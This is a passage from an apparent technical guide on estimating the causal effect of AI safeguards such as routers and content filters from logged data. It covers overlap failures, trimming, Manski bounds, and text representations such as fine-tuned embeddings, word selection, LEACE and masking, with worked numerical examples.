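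| What the reward model learned from | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| True quality plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Logged performance | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Logged performance, with popularity in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logged performance, with popularity as a numerical input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Performance after subtraction (DeconfoundLM) | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The untrained model scored 0.45, so in the hard version the other methods learned almost nothing, even the two that had popularity as an input. A model given popularity could in principle separate out its contribution, but these models did not, which is a good reason to handle an important confounder explicitly rather than rely on a large network to do it. The workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* also compares DeconfoundLM with ODIN, which trains a reward model to ignore a known confounder. When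 the confounder was entangled with quality, DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than ODIN and the other baselines.

The simulation matches the method's assumptions, since its outcomes are sums and popularity is recorded. Real data would be a harder test, but Loghmani didn't apply the correction to his real datasets because nobody knows the true effect of the confounders there. For a safeguard, subtraction could suit recorded nuisances such as the time of day or a change of grader, but it can't remove a user's intent, because intent isn't recorded.

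The sum also describes risk poorly. The router in the running example helps far more with high-risk requests than with low-risk ones, so its effect depends on the confounder. A regression that assumes one constant effect plus a separate term for risk would estimate the effect at −3.2 points. That is about twice the average effect and half the effect on the treated, because the regression gives most weight to the groups where treatment was least predictable. The augmented estimator avoids this problem because it lets the effect differ between requests and then averages over the group the analyst chose.

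## Why does overlap fail when the input is rich?

A safeguard's decision depends on its input. The more of that input the log contains, the better a model can predict the decision, and the harder it is to find similar requests that the safeguard treated differently.

### A fixed rule leaves no comparison

Suppose a router scores each text and sends everything above 0.7 to the fallback model. Unconfoundedness then holds automatically because, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, the treatment is a constant once X is known, and a constant is independent of the potential outcomes. But overlap fails, because the propensity score is 1 for texts above the threshold and 0 for the rest. Inverse weighting would require dividing by zero, and an outcome model for untreated requests would have to predict harm for texts unlike any it was trained on. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent)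 Overlap Violations* (2022) describes the same problem in studies where the treatment is a property of the text itself, such as a polite tone.

The running example has overlap among high-risk requests only because the table reduces each one to the label "high-risk". The router treated 80% of them, so each has a propensity score of 0.8. If the router follows a fixed rule and the analyst adds the full text, the 8,000 requests the router caught have a score of 1 and the 2,000 it missed have a score of 0. Leaving out the text is harmless only if whatever separated the caught requests from the missed ones is unrelated to harm, and users who disguise what they want are a reason to doubt that.

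If the log contains identical inputs that the safeguard treated differently, something outside the recorded input caused the difference. The data look the same whether the cause was harmless randomness, such as a deliberate coin flip, or a hidden confounder, such as the account's history. An analyst who has the full text and still finds plenty of overlap should ask the engineers what produced it before using it.

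*A First Course in Causal Inference* also gives a philosophical objection to estimating effects without overlap. If a unit always receives the treatment, it may not be meaningful to ask what would have happened without it. This seems less of a problem for safeguards than for many other treatments. A company could switch its router off, so the outcome without it is well defined even though the log never shows it.

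### How much overlap an estimator needs

Propensity scores don't have to reach 0 or 1 to cause trouble. Most modern estimators need strict overlap, which means that for some fixed margin η above zero, every request's propensity score lies between η and 1 − η. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, explain why, using a known lower limit on the variance of an estimate from n requests:

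variance ≥ (1/n) × E[Var(Y(1) | X)/e(X) + Var(Y(0) | X)/(1 − e(X)) + (effect at X − average effect)²]

The limit applies to any well-behaved estimator that assumes no particular form for the outcome model, including double machine learning. Because the propensity score appears in the denominators, the variance grows without bound as scores approach 0 or 1.

The running example shows how fast this happens. The table varies only the share of high-risk requests that the router treats, and keeps the example's harm rates and 100,000 requests. The last column is the smallest possible standard error for the average effect, whose true value is −1.54 points.

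| High-risk requests treated | High-risk requests left untreated | Smallest standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 0.13 points |
| 99% | 100 | 0.41 points |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1.27 points |
| 100% | 0 | No finite value |

At 99.9%, the log is the same size, but ten requests have to represent 10,000. The computed standard error may not reflect this. On average, two of those ten requests would end in harm, but there is about a one in nine chance that none would. In that case, the augmented estimator would put the harm rate for high-risk requests without the router at zero. The estimated average effect would be +0.46 points, which has the wrong sign, and its standard error of about 0.1 would make it look precise.

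### What strict overlap implies for a thousand features

Analysts often add features to make unconfoundedness more plausible. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this makes overlap less plausible, because more features usually predict treatment better. Their main results quantify how restrictive strict overlap becomes as features are added.

By Bayes' theorem, a limit on the propensity score is also a limit on how differently the two groups can be distributed. If the safeguard treats half the requests and η is 0.1, no kind of text can be more than nine times as common in one group as in the other. Every feature that differs between the groups uses up some of this allowance. For a half-treated log, their Theorem 1 gives

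distance between the groups' means ≤ √λ × √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4)

where the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one across all features. The symbol λ is the largest variance that the features have in any single direction, taken from whichever group has the smaller value. The right-hand side has no term for the number of features, so the allowance does not grow as the analyst adds more of them. Their Corollary 1 divides both sides by the square root of that number, which gives a limit on the average difference per feature.

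With 1,024 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, λ is also 1. If η = 0.1, the second square root is √(11.11 − 4) = 2.67, and dividing by √1,024 = 32 gives 0.083. The treated and untreated groups can therefore differ by at most 0.083 standard deviations per feature, on average. With 16 features, the limit is 0.67. (*A First Course in Causal Inference* restates the result with a looser constant, which gives 0.167 for 1,024 features.) A few features could still differ a lot if nearly all the others were balanced. But a safeguard is meant to pick out a particular kind of text, and dangerous requests probably differ from ordinary ones in topic, vocabulary, length and tone at once.

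Embedding coordinates are correlated, which loosens this limit. If all 1,024 coordinates are mixtures of 16 underlying quantities that contribute equally, the same total variance lies in 16 directions instead of 1,024. λ then rises from 1 to 64, √λ from 1 to 8, and the limit goes back up to 0.67. The groups can differ in many coordinates because those coordinates mostly repeat the same few differences. For the limit to stay above zero as the number of features grows, nearly all of the variance must lie in a fixed number of directions. That may be roughly true of some embeddings, so the bound on means alone doesn't show that overlap fails for them.

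The other limits that D'Amour and colleagues derive are just as strict when features are correlated. One of them caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence all the features together give about which group a text came from. In the half-treated case with η = 0.1, the divergence is at most about 2.5 bits, however many features there are. This total is the sum of what each feature adds to the earlier ones, so 1,024 features can add at most 0.0025 bits each on average.

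Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict treatment with an accuracy above 1 − η, or 90% in this case. The best guess for any text is the more likely treatment, which has a probability of at most 1 − η. But the safeguard is itself a classifier, and anyone with its input and its rule could predict its decisions perfectly. A single logged column, the score, can therefore destroy overlap as completely as a thousand embedding coordinates. Having more features makes it more likely that the analyst's model will find the rule.

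An analyst can use this limit to test for overlap. If a model predicts treatment on held-out requests with 97% accuracy, strict overlap with a margin of 0.1 is impossible. High accuracy is harder to interpret when treatment is rare. If a safeguard acts on 1% of traffic, the average propensity score is 0.01, so the margin cannot exceed 0.01, and a model that predicts "untreated" for every request is right 99% of the time.

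How often these problems arise with text is still partly unknown. In 2020, Keith and colleagues listed the implications of D'Amour's results for text among the field's open problems. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulated data in which the underlying confounder had reasonable overlap, but the share of propensity scores extreme enough to need clipping rose rapidly with the number of text features.

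### When the router treats every high-risk request

Suppose the running example's router improves until it treats all 10,000 high-risk requests, and 10% of them still end in harm. Without the router, the harm rate among these requests could have been anything from 0% to 100%, because the log contains no untreated ones. The router's effect on them therefore lies between 10 − 100 = −90 points and 10 − 0 = +10 points, so it may have prevented up to 9,000 harmful responses or caused up to 1,000.

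Statisticians call these no-assumption bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. The range would stay 100 points wide even with a billion requests, whereas a confidence interval narrows as the log grows. The range also always includes zero, so the bounds alone can never show that a safeguard works.

The low-risk requests still have overlap, and if we assume unconfoundedness for them, their effect is −0.6 points as before. Combining them with the high-risk requests gives an average effect between −9.5 and +0.5 points. This range is narrower than the one for high-risk requests alone because those requests make up only a tenth of traffic. They make up 69% of treated requests, so the effect on the treated is between −62 and +7 points.

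Mild assumptions can narrow the range. If the router never turns a harmless response into a harmful one, its effect on high-risk requests lies between −90 and 0 points. This assumption could be false, since a fallback model may be easier to manipulate than the model it replaces. It always holds for a filter, because a blocked request produces no response, so the effect of blocking lies between −100 and 0 points.

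Estimating the effect on the treated requires overlap on only one side. D'Amour and colleagues give the strict version of this condition as e(X) ≤ 1 − η, where e(X) is the propensity score. This helps when treatment is rare, since the analyst can ignore the large volume of ordinary traffic. It doesn't help with a fixed rule, which gives every treated request a propensity score of exactly 1. The condition is easiest to meet when the safeguard is inconsistent, but the analyst still has to explain the inconsistency.

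### Trimming and overlap weights answer a different question

The most common response to poor overlap is trimming, which means dropping cases with extreme propensity scores. *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity* (2023) describes a standard rule that excludes cases with scores outside 0.1 to 0.9. In the original running example, this removes all 90,000 low-risk requests, whose score is 0.05. The estimate from the remaining requests, −10 points, is correct for high-risk requests but is not the router's effect on traffic as a whole. When the router treats every high-risk request, those requests have a score of 1, so the rule removes the entire log.

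D'Amour and colleagues also give a limit on how much of a log can remain after trimming. The share of requests with scores between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best possible treatment classifier, divided by η. If a model can predict a safeguard's actions with 99% accuracy, trimming at η = 0.1 keeps at most 10% of the log. At 99.9% accuracy, it keeps at most 1%. The remaining requests are borderline cases, where the safeguard might or might not have acted. Estimating the effect on these requests is useful to a company considering whether to make its filter slightly stricter or looser, but the company can learn little from it about the blatant requests that the safeguard was built to stop.

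Overlap weights do something similar without a sharp cutoff. Each request gets the weight e(X)(1 − e(X)), which is largest at a propensity score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. In medicine, this emphasizes patients for whom doctors might reasonably have chosen either treatment. In the running example, the weights are 0.16 for high-risk requests and 0.0475 for low-risk ones, and the weighted effect is −3.2 points. The constant-effect regression in the previous section gave the same figure because it uses these weights implicitly. If the router treats every high-risk request, those requests get zero weight and the estimate becomes −0.6 points. The safeguard now covers more requests, but it appears less than a fifth as effective because the estimate excludes the requests where it has a large effect.

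Changing the question is sometimes acceptable. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) points out that trimming and overlap weights target a subpopulation, as the effect on the treated does. But a company can explain why it cares about the requests its safeguard acted on, whereas analysts use the propensity score to define the overlap population for statistical convenience. An analyst who reports an estimate for the overlap population should at least describe which requests it contains. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) treats this description as a goal in its own right, because readers who want to act on a study need to know which cases its evidence covers.

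Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026), in *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap*, try to return to the original question, the average effect over all requests. They raise the overlap weight to a power β, so that β = 1 gives the ordinary overlap weight and β = 0 counts every request equally. They estimate the weighted effect at several values of β above zero, where the estimates are more stable, then fit a polynomial and extrapolate it to β = 0. In the original running example, ignoring sampling noise, the weighted effects at β = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are −1.83, −2.19 and −2.63 points. A quadratic through these values gives −1.55 at β = 0, close to the true average effect of −1.54.

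The method still assumes that every propensity score lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the router treats every high-risk request, those requests get zero weight at every positive β. The weighted effects and the extrapolated value are then all −0.6, although the true average effect is still −1.54. The analyst would see a flat line, with no sign of the error. Orihara and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate extrapolation. It can give a usable estimate if the safeguard was applied nearly consistently, but not if there were no exceptions.

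### Extrapolating with an outcome model

An outcome model produces a prediction for any text, but when the log has no untreated examples of that kind of text, the prediction of its untreated outcome depends on the form of the model. Suppose again that the router treats every high-risk request. Among low-risk requests, it cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.6 percentage points, or 60%. A model that assumes the same effect in percentage points for everyone would estimate an effect of −0.6 points for high-risk requests too. A model that assumes the same proportional effect would imply that the 10% harm rate among treated high-risk requests would have been 25% without the router, an effect of −15 points. Both models fit the log perfectly, but their estimates differ by a factor of 25, and the true effect is −10 points.

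A weaker assumption is that harm changes gradually as requests change. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that the expected outcomes of two cases differ by at most L times the distance between them. This is the Lipschitz condition from the previous section, with L set to a specific value. Comparable cases near a case without overlap then give an upper and a lower bound on its expected outcome. The bounds are tight when L is small and widen to the no-assumption bounds when L is very large.

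They tested this on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site showed news articles at random. They discarded visits to imitate a log in which users who seemed unlikely to click had seen only the more promising articles. They then estimated the click rate of policies that would show some of those users the other articles too. Up to 16.8% of visits lacked overlap. An ordinary outcome model overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the no-assumption bounds, and for larger L they consistently intersected the confidence interval from the random data.

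The Yahoo data described each user with five numbers between 0 and 1. Khan and colleagues warn that in very high-dimensional spaces most points are far apart, so the bounds become loose. With 1,024 independent features of variance 1, two random texts are typically about √2,048 ≈ 45 units apart, and even the nearest of 100,000 is not much closer. A harm rate can only vary between 0 and 1, so a text at that distance provides no information unless L, the most the harm rate can change per unit of distance, is below about 0.022. Text may also violate the assumption that such a limit holds, since changing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one while barely changing its embedding.

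The right value of L is unknown and can't be determined from the log. The steepest slope among requests with overlap is only a lower limit, because harm may change faster elsewhere. This seems likely for a safeguard, since the requests it always treats are the ones its designers thought most dangerous. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value. An analyst can instead calculate how large L would have to be before the conclusion failed, then judge whether harm could plausibly change that fast.

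Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, use the same idea to check trimmed estimates. They keep the usual confidence interval for the cases with good overlap and calculate worst-case bounds for the rest, using the slopes among the cases with good overlap as a guide to plausible values of L. To show why the check is needed, they took 539 people from a randomized experiment on bonuses for unemployed workers in Pennsylvania, which gave them a reliable estimate of the true effect. They then simulated observational data in which the people with the most extreme predicted effects had propensity scores close to zero. As this group grew, the trimmed estimator's confidence intervals contained the true effect less often. A safeguard's log probably has the same pattern, because the requests with the most extreme scores are also the ones where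 the safeguard should matter most.

The analyst can also keep every request but remove some of the information about each one. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to drop features that help predict treatment but are not needed for unconfoundedness. Suppose the router missed 2,000 high-risk requests only because of spelling mistakes, and spelling has no effect on whether the answer is harmful. The analyst could then ignore spelling and use the missed requests as a fair comparison group for the 8,000 it caught. But if users had misspelled words on purpose to get past the classifier, ignoring spelling would hide a confounder.

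## Can a compressed representation stand in for the full input?

Ignoring spelling, as in the last example, means adjusting for a shorter description of each request instead of the full text. An analyst can do this systematically by adjusting for a representation, which is a list of numbers computed from the input, such as an embedding. The propensity and outcome models learn more easily from a good representation than from the full text. The analyst also can no longer tell from it exactly which requests the safeguard treated, so overlap can return. But if the representation loses the confounder, the estimate moves back towards the raw comparison.

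### What a representation has to keep

*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) sorts the information in an input by what it affects. The table applies this scheme to a router's log.

| What the information affects | Example | If the representation drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | A typing error that confuses the classifier but not the model that answers | No bias, and overlap improves |
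| Outcome only | A harmless-looking topic on which the model often slips | No bias in the average, but effects on particular kinds of request blur together |
| Both | How dangerous the request is | Confounding bias |
| Neither | A greeting | No loss |

An ideal representation keeps everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and drops whatever predicts treatment alone. But nobody labels the information in a text this way, so a method has to infer the labels from the log.

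Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, proved that if the full text is enough to adjust for confounding, so is either of two very short summaries. One is the propensity score, e(X). The other is the pair of predicted outcomes, m₀(X) and m₁(X), which are the chances of a harmful response without and with treatment. Keeping only the part of one summary that the other can predict is also enough.

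The propensity score is a useless summary when the router follows a fixed rule. It reproduces the router's decisions exactly, so it accounts for every confounder but leaves no overlap between treated and untreated requests. Predicted outcomes are more promising. If two requests have the same chance of ending in harm with the router and the same chance without it, they get the same pair of predictions, even if a typing error led the router to treat only one of them.

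### Training an embedding on treatment and outcome

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to simultaneously predict the treatment, the outcome, and words hidden from the text. Predicting the treatment and outcome helps the embedding keep confounders. Predicting hidden words also helps, because people's judgments of a text depend on its meaning, so a model that represents language well should also represent the confounders.

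This was tested on real texts and treatments with simulated outcomes, so the true effect was known. One dataset had 90,000 comments from three Reddit forums, where the treatment was a label showing the author's gender and the simulated outcome also depended on the forum. Another had 11,778 computer science papers, and the simulated chance of acceptance depended on whether the title contained a fashionable word such as "neural". The table shows estimates that use only the outcome model.

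| Text representation | Reddit (truth 1.00) | Papers (truth 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw comparison) | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| BERT embeddings without further training | −15.0 | −0.25 |
| Proportions of topics in the text | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| BERT trained on treatment and outcome | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| BERT trained on all three tasks | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Only the estimates in the last row are close to the truth on both datasets. The very large error in the second row may come from the regression rather than the embeddings, since Schulte and colleagues got unbiased estimates from BERT embeddings without further training. The full method also failed once, when the Reddit outcomes were noisy and there was little confounding to remove. It gave an estimate of 1.50, while the raw comparison gave 0.99.

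Veitch and colleagues require the treatment and the outcome to be external to the text. A safeguard's log resembles this setup, because the filter's action and the harm in the response are both external to the request. But their simulations had overlap, since each forum contained comments with both labels. If a safeguard follows a fixed rule, an embedding trained to predict treatment learns that rule and retains the confounders along with everything else the classifier uses.

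### Using the predicted outcomes as the representation

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* addresses this problem for treatments that are properties of the text itself. It calls the overlap violation apparent because the part of the text that reveals the treatment may not be a confounder.

A language model first learns to predict the outcome with and without treatment. The analyst then discards the text and keeps only the two predictions, m₀ and m₁. A second, much simpler model estimates the propensity score from this pair, and the predictions and the propensity score go into the usual doubly robust formula. A function of two numbers is easy to learn from a moderate amount of data, so the method's accuracy depends mainly on the outcome model.

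The language model is also trained to predict the treatment, although the method never uses that prediction. Without this task, the network may lose information that matters for confounding but barely improves its outcome predictions. A later comparison of methods supports including the task. On simulated yes/no outcomes for Amazon reviews, TextCause, which has no treatment task, had a bias of 0.153, almost the same as the raw comparison's 0.151.

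The original experiments used 10,685 reviews of music products. The treatment was whether a review gave five stars rather than one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. In one setting with strong confounding and a true effect of 1, the average error was 0.38 with the outcome model alone and 0.06 with the two-stage method. Across eight settings, the two-stage method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 57% and 87% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for the outcome model alone. This is still below 95%, so a company relying on these intervals would be overconfident.

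A safeguard with a fixed rule also appears to violate overlap, because the text determines its action. In the earlier case, the router missed 2,000 high-risk requests only because of harmless typing errors. An outcome model that learns to ignore typing errors gives all 10,000 high-risk requests the same pair of predictions, 20% and 10%. The router treated 8,000 of these requests, so the propensity score given this pair is 0.8. Overlap therefore holds given the predictions, and the estimate is correct.

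The second stage can also show when overlap has really failed. If the router treats every high-risk request, the propensity score is 1 for every request with a predicted harm rate of 10% under treatment, and the analyst can see that there are no similar untreated requests for comparison.

It can't show whether the predictions themselves are right. All the untreated high-risk requests in this example contain typing errors, so the log contains no evidence about how correctly spelled ones would have turned out without the router. The model has to assume that both kinds would have turned out alike. If the errors were a deliberate disguise, as in the earlier example where the true effect on the treated was only −1.5 points, the method would still estimate −6.6.

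### Selecting the words that matter

It is hard to tell which parts of a request an embedding has kept. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* instead selects a small set of words from each text and adjusts only for those. A selector network gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, and a second network predicts treatment and outcome from the weighted words. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes selections that keep too much of the text.

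A further penalty is meant to stop the selector from dropping confounders. It uses the prediction errors, or residuals, for treatment and outcome, which should be independent if the selected words contain all the confounding and the noise in treatment and outcome is independent of everything else. If that noise assumption holds, dependence between the residuals shows that the selection misses some confounding, but independence doesn't prove that it captures all of it.

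The noise assumption is a serious problem for safeguards, where treatment and harm are both yes-or-no variables. The outcome residual averages zero in the treated and untreated groups whichever words the selector keeps, because m₁ and m₀ are the mean outcomes given those words. The test can therefore detect dependence only from the spread or shape of the residuals, and for a yes-or-no outcome the spread changes with the mean. In the running example, adjusting for risk level is correct, but high-risk requests have a harm rate of 10% when treated and 20% when untreated, so their squared residuals average 0.09 and 0.16. With a large enough log, the test would reject the correct adjustment. The assumption is more reasonable for a continuous outcome, such as a harm score with similar noise at every level.

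The method did work in a simulation built on hospital notes for patients with sepsis. Whether a note mentioned infection or shock determined the chance of treatment and, with added noise, the outcome. The table gives the results of doubly robust estimation over 200 runs. Propensity scores below 0.03 or above 0.97 counted as extreme.

| Method | Extreme propensity scores | Average error | How often the 95% interval held the truth |
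|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding method of Veitch and colleagues | 31.0% | 0.35 | 87.5% |
| Word selection, no residual penalty | 17.4% | 0.28 | 90% |
| Word selection, with residual penalty | 10.7% | 0.26 | 90% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from selecting fewer words, and the residual penalty added little. The penalty did change which words the selector chose. The most important words then included all five that the simulation used as confounders, such as "pneumonia" and "hypotension", whereas most of the top words chosen without the penalty were unrelated to the confounders. However, a simulation in which a few keywords account for all the confounding favours a method that selects words. Intent in a chatbot request may instead depend on how its parts fit together.

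The researchers also studied the effect of real treatment with intravenous fluids on readmission to intensive care. Word selection reduced the share of extreme propensity scores from 20% to zero, and the doubly robust estimate went from −0.12 to −0.03, with a much smaller standard deviation. Nobody knows the true effect, and dropping a confounder would also remove extreme scores and make the estimate more stable, so these improvements alone don't show that the selection was right.

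### Subtracting or erasing the treatment

A more direct approach removes information about the treatment from an existing embedding. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, for experiments on the effects of writing style. They use a language model to write many versions of a reply, turning an internal feature such as "insults" up or down, and the treatment is a high rather than a low level of that feature. Turning up insults may also change the topic or length, so the analyst needs to adjust for the rest of the text. But a full embedding also encodes the insults and predicts treatment almost perfectly.

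Their remedy is residualization. A model predicts each coordinate of the embedding from the treatment, and the analyst subtracts the prediction from the actual value. A simpler version drops the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the texts vary most, because much of the treatment information was found there.

They also prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between the two groups after adjustment, and L is the most the expected outcome can change per unit of difference. In the running example with no adjustment, the share of high-risk requests differs by 0.617 between the groups, and risk changes the harm rate by at most 0.19. The limit is then 2 × 0.19 × 0.617, or about 23 percentage points, while the actual bias in the average effect is about 6.65 points. The limit is hard to use on a real log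 because δ involves features that the analyst can't measure separately.

In the simulations, residualization substantially reduced bias compared with adjusting for the full embedding. But the simulations generated outcomes from the residualized embeddings, so the information that residualization removed could not have been a confounder. Each original text also had versions in both the treated and untreated groups, which ruled out the large differences between groups that a safeguard creates by choosing which inputs to treat.

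Because of those differences, subtracting each group's mean from the embeddings in a safeguard's log can remove the information needed to adjust for risk. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate, equal to 1 for high-risk requests and 0 for low-risk ones. Its mean is 0.64 in the treated group and 0.023 in the untreated group. After subtraction, both means are zero, so a linear regression has no difference in risk to adjust for and returns the raw estimate of +5.1 points. A more flexible model does no better, because the coordinate now has four values, one for each combination of risk and treatment. Each value occurs in only one group, so the groups no longer overlap.

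LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from an embedding, also fails to adjust for confounding. It makes the smallest linear change that stops any linear classifier from predicting the concept. If the concept is treatment, this change gives every coordinate the same mean in the treated and untreated groups. Confounders predict treatment by definition, so LEACE also removes linear information about them. In the one-coordinate example, it would erase the coordinate completely.

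Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, tested LEACE on simulated documents made of topics. The true effect was 0.5, and the raw comparison was too high by 0.110. After LEACE, outcome regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all had a bias of 0.110, the same as the raw comparison. LEACE solved the overlap problem, leaving almost no extreme propensity scores, but it did so by removing the information the analyst needed to adjust for.

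### Masking the words that define the treatment

Neubrander and colleagues propose removing only the words that define the treatment. Their method applies to treatments that a word list can identify, such as positive or negative sentiment. In a study of how reviews affect sales, the analyst might delete "loved" and "hated" before computing the representation. The product category remains in the text, so the analyst can still adjust for it.

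Masking the text provably preserves overlap if the masked text contains no further information about treatment once we know the true confounders. Any information the remaining words contain about treatment then comes from the confounders, which have overlap by assumption.

In the simulation with topics, adjusting for the full text left 99.98% of documents with extreme propensity scores (below 0.1 or above 0.9). Masking reduced this to 1.7%. The bias of the doubly robust estimator fell from 0.020 to 0.009, and its mean squared error fell by more than half.

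Deleting words can make a sentence hard for a language model to interpret, so for those models the method replaces the words with masks instead. The masks can also reveal which documents were treated, for instance if only treated documents contain any. Neubrander and colleagues therefore trained the model on masked text but gave it the original text when making the final estimates. They also penalized extreme propensity scores during training, adjusting the penalty to keep the scores of about 90% of documents between 0.1 and 0.9.

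The test used about 13,500 Amazon reviews, with each product's reviews combined into one text. With yes/no outcomes, masking reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 under weak confounding. Under strong confounding, it reduced the bias from 0.235 to 0.100, so over 40% remained. The two-stage method did worse than masking on these outcomes. Even after extreme scores were limited, its bias under weak confounding was 0.169, higher than that of the raw comparison. With continuous outcomes, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, and one version of the two-stage method had a slightly lower mean squared error than masking under strong confounding.

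Masking achieved high overlap in this test, with 96% to 98% of scores in the target range for yes/no outcomes, partly because a penalty enforced it. More importantly, Neubrander and colleagues extracted the simulation's confounders from the masked text, so the test could not include the case a safeguard's analyst has most reason to worry about, where masking removes a confounder.

### Prediction error as a warning sign

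*The Confounder Trap* also suggests checking any representation by training a classifier to predict treatment from it and measuring the error on held-out documents. If the error is 1%, D'Amour and colleagues' limit on trimming implies that at most 10% of documents have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

If a document's propensity score lies between η and 1 − η, even the best possible classifier gets its treatment wrong with probability at least η. The share of such documents is therefore at most that classifier's overall error rate divided by η. The analyst never knows this error rate, but it can't exceed the true error rate of any other classifier, so one accurate classifier is enough to show that overlap is poor. An inaccurate classifier leaves the question open, because a better one might still find the rule that assigns treatment.

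A very low error in predicting treatment suggests that the representation contains more than the confounders. In the running example, someone who knew only the risk level would guess "treated" for high-risk requests and "untreated" for the rest, and would be wrong for 20% of the high-risk requests and 5% of the low-risk ones, or 6.5% overall. An error near zero would mean that the representation also contained information about whatever else affects routing. If the representation had no useful information, the best guess would always be "untreated", which is wrong for the 12.5% of requests that are treated. An error near 12.5% would therefore mean that the representation had lost most of the information about risk.

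The 6.5% figure isn't available for real logs, because the true confounders are unknown. Even an error of exactly 6.5% wouldn't prove that the representation had kept the right information, because features that affect only treatment could predict treatment equally well.

The fixed range from 0.1 to 0.9 is misleading when a safeguard rarely acts. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 of 100,000 requests completely at random. Overlap is then excellent for estimating the effect on the treated, since there are 99 comparable allowed requests for each blocked one. But every propensity score is 0.01, which is outside the range, and guessing "untreated" every time gives an error of only 1%. Both results would wrongly suggest that overlap is very poor.

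An analyst should compare the classifier's error with the error from always guessing the more common action. For the effect on the treated, it is more useful to count the treated requests with scores above, say, 0.9. At those scores, there is fewer than one untreated request for every nine treated ones.

### When a filter's trigger words also predict harm

Masking transfers badly to safeguards because the treatment is different. In the study of reviews, the words "loved" and "hated" are the treatment, so adjusting for them would remove the effect on sales that the analyst wants to estimate. In a safeguard's log, the treatment is the block or the switch to another model. The words that trigger it come earlier, and any influence they have on harm is confounding.

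Suppose that, in the running example, a request is high-risk exactly when it contains a word such as "exploit", and that the router relies mostly on this word. If the analyst masks the word, high-risk requests can no longer be distinguished from the others. The propensity score becomes 0.125 for every request, which looks like perfect overlap, and the estimate returns to +5.1 points. The filter appears to cause harm because the analyst can no longer adjust for the higher risk of the requests routed to it.

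Subtraction and LEACE have the same problem. The two-stage method keeps a trigger word if the word helps predict harm, so it is the better starting point for a safeguard. This advantage depends on having enough labels. Harm is rare, and untreated dangerous requests are rarer still, so the outcome model may have only a few hundred relevant examples to learn from. If it doesn't learn a word's connection with harm, the method drops that word just as masking would.

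Some text is safe to mask. If a classifier scores requests too high because they contain "kill the process", an ordinary computing instruction, the phrase may affect treatment without affecting harm. A provider can check this by replay, which means running stored requests offline through a model or safeguard that did not handle them at the time. It could run the requests with and without the phrase through the classifier, to see whether the score changes, and then through the answering model, to see whether the rate of harmful responses changes. A phrase that changes only the score is a good candidate for masking, unless it also indicates something about the user that affects harm in another way, as when malicious users adopt technical phrasing as a disguise.

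### How much bias a small loss can cause

Adjusting for a representation that captures nearly all the information about risk can still give a very wrong estimate, because high-risk requests are rare and the router treats them very differently from other requests. Suppose the representation sorts requests into high-risk and low-risk groups, with occasional mistakes that are unrelated to the router's action, and the analyst adjusts for the group.

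| Requests in the correct group | Estimated average effect | Estimated effect on the treated |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.54 points | −6.6 points |
| 99% | −0.86 points | −2.9 points |
| 90% | +1.7 points | +3.5 points |

When the representation is 99% accurate, the estimate misses more than half of the effect on the treated. The representation puts 900 low-risk requests in the high-risk group, and the router had left 855 of them untreated. The group has only 1,980 untreated requests that really are high-risk, so adding the 855 lowers the harm rate among its untreated requests from 20% to 14.3%. The harm rate among treated requests hardly changes, so the router looks much less effective. At 90% accuracy, the estimate has the wrong sign.

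Melnychuk and colleagues call the bias that arises when a representation loses information about confounders "representation-induced confounding bias". They note that many methods for estimating effects rely on theory that assumes the full input can be recovered from the representation, but few methods enforce this. Some methods also make the treated and untreated groups look alike in the representation. Doing this too strongly removes confounders, as LEACE does.

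They therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect that allow for what the representation may have lost. They estimate how much the propensity score given the full input differs from the propensity score given the representation, then work out how badly a difference of that size could distort the comparison. In a conventional sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders, the analyst has to guess this difference. Here the analyst can estimate it from the log, because the confounders missing from the representation are still in the full input. In their experiments, decision rules that used the bounds, and deferred when the answer was unclear, made fewer mistakes than rules that used the original estimates.

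The bounds may be very wide for a safeguard. In the 99% example, the low-risk group contains 100 high-risk requests. The odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for these requests but about 0.054 to 1 for the whole group, a 75-fold difference. The calculation compares only treatment probabilities, so losing information that affects treatment alone, such as a harmless typing error that fooled the classifier, widens the bounds just as losing a confounder does.

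The method also assumes overlap given the full input. If the router follows a fixed rule, the propensity score given the full text is 0 or 1, so no finite factor bounds the difference between its odds and the odds given the representation. Only the no-assumption bounds remain. The method can therefore check a representation meant to make estimation easier, but it can't support one meant to restore overlap.

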